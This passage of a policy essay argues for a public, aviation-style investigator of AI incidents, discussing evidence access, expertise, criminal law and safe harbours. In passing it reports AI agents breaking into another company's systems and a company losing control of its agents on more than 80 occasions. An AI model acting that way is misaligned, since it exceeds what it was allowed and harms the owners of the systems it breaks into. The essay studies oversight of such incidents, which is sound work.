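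Without such a body, law officers and politicians have done part of the job. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Soviet prosecutors likewise preserved the Chernobyl data that investigators later needed. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company's written answers are much weaker evidence than its logs, because the company decides what the answers include.

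Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills proposed in Congress that July. One would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other would require security audits by government-accredited auditors. Halting a model limits the damage and an audit may prevent some of it, but neither measure amounts to a right to find out why an incident happened.

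### Objections

AI companies have valuable secrets, and the transcripts of a hacking incident may contain working instructions for another attack. Aircraft manufacturers have secrets too, and American law lets them give the NTSB confidential designs and limits what the agency may publish. It matters most who decides what to leave out. OpenAI decided that for its own inquiry, whereas a public investigator could hear the company's objections and then decide. The risk of leaks would remain, and a stolen model would do far more damage than a stolen drawing of a door lock. Investigators could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood's researchers did.

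Expertise is harder to secure. A minister today could say of AI what Macmillan said of Windscale, that the real experts all work for the people under investigation. The NTSB's party system is a partial answer, because it lets a small staff borrow a manufacturer's engineers without giving up control of the investigation. But investigators of an AI failure would also have to borrow the company's computers. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, and its software picked out 9.2 million for closer reading by Claude. At one minute each, a person would need about 85 working years to read those. Investigators therefore have to use AI to read the evidence, preferably a model from a company other than the one under investigation.

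Criminal law creates a more serious conflict. When a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI. This seldom happens, because pilots and engineers rarely mean to crash aircraft. But breaking into someone's computer is normally a crime, so a similar rule for AI could hand most break-ins by AI agents to the police. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case under federal hacking law, but courts would first have to decide whose intent counts when an agent acts by itself. Until they do, a company's lawyers will probably advise its engineers to say as little as possible. Arnold and Llerena's priority rule would help when agencies compete, but witnesses would also need some assurance about how prosecutors could use their statements.

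Critics can also ask how a board would know when to start, since nobody agrees on what an AI incident is. Annex 13 defines an accident by simple facts, such as a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or its disappearance, and lists examples of less serious events. A list of observable events would also work for AI, and LawAI's proposals for California contain one, but it would not settle how to count those events. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the same question applies to California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions. An investigator can start work without answering it, but measuring whether incidents are becoming more common requires an answer.

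The last objection is that a no-blame inquiry would protect companies that deserve punishment, but in principle courts can still try them separately. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash did not shield the company, since prosecutors had already decided not to charge it. Giving companies immunity in return for reports is riskier. LawAI suggests that Europe might offer AI developers a "safe harbour" from sanctions like the one in aviation, or a softer promise to treat those who report everything as acting in good faith. A safe harbour for AI developers would protect the company itself, whereas NASA's scheme mostly protects individual pilots who admit their own mistakes, and excludes accidents and crimes.

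Aviation has tried that as well. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose their own violations and correct them at once. But in March 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for fatigue cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft, the FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let it keep flying them for several days. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in several. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.
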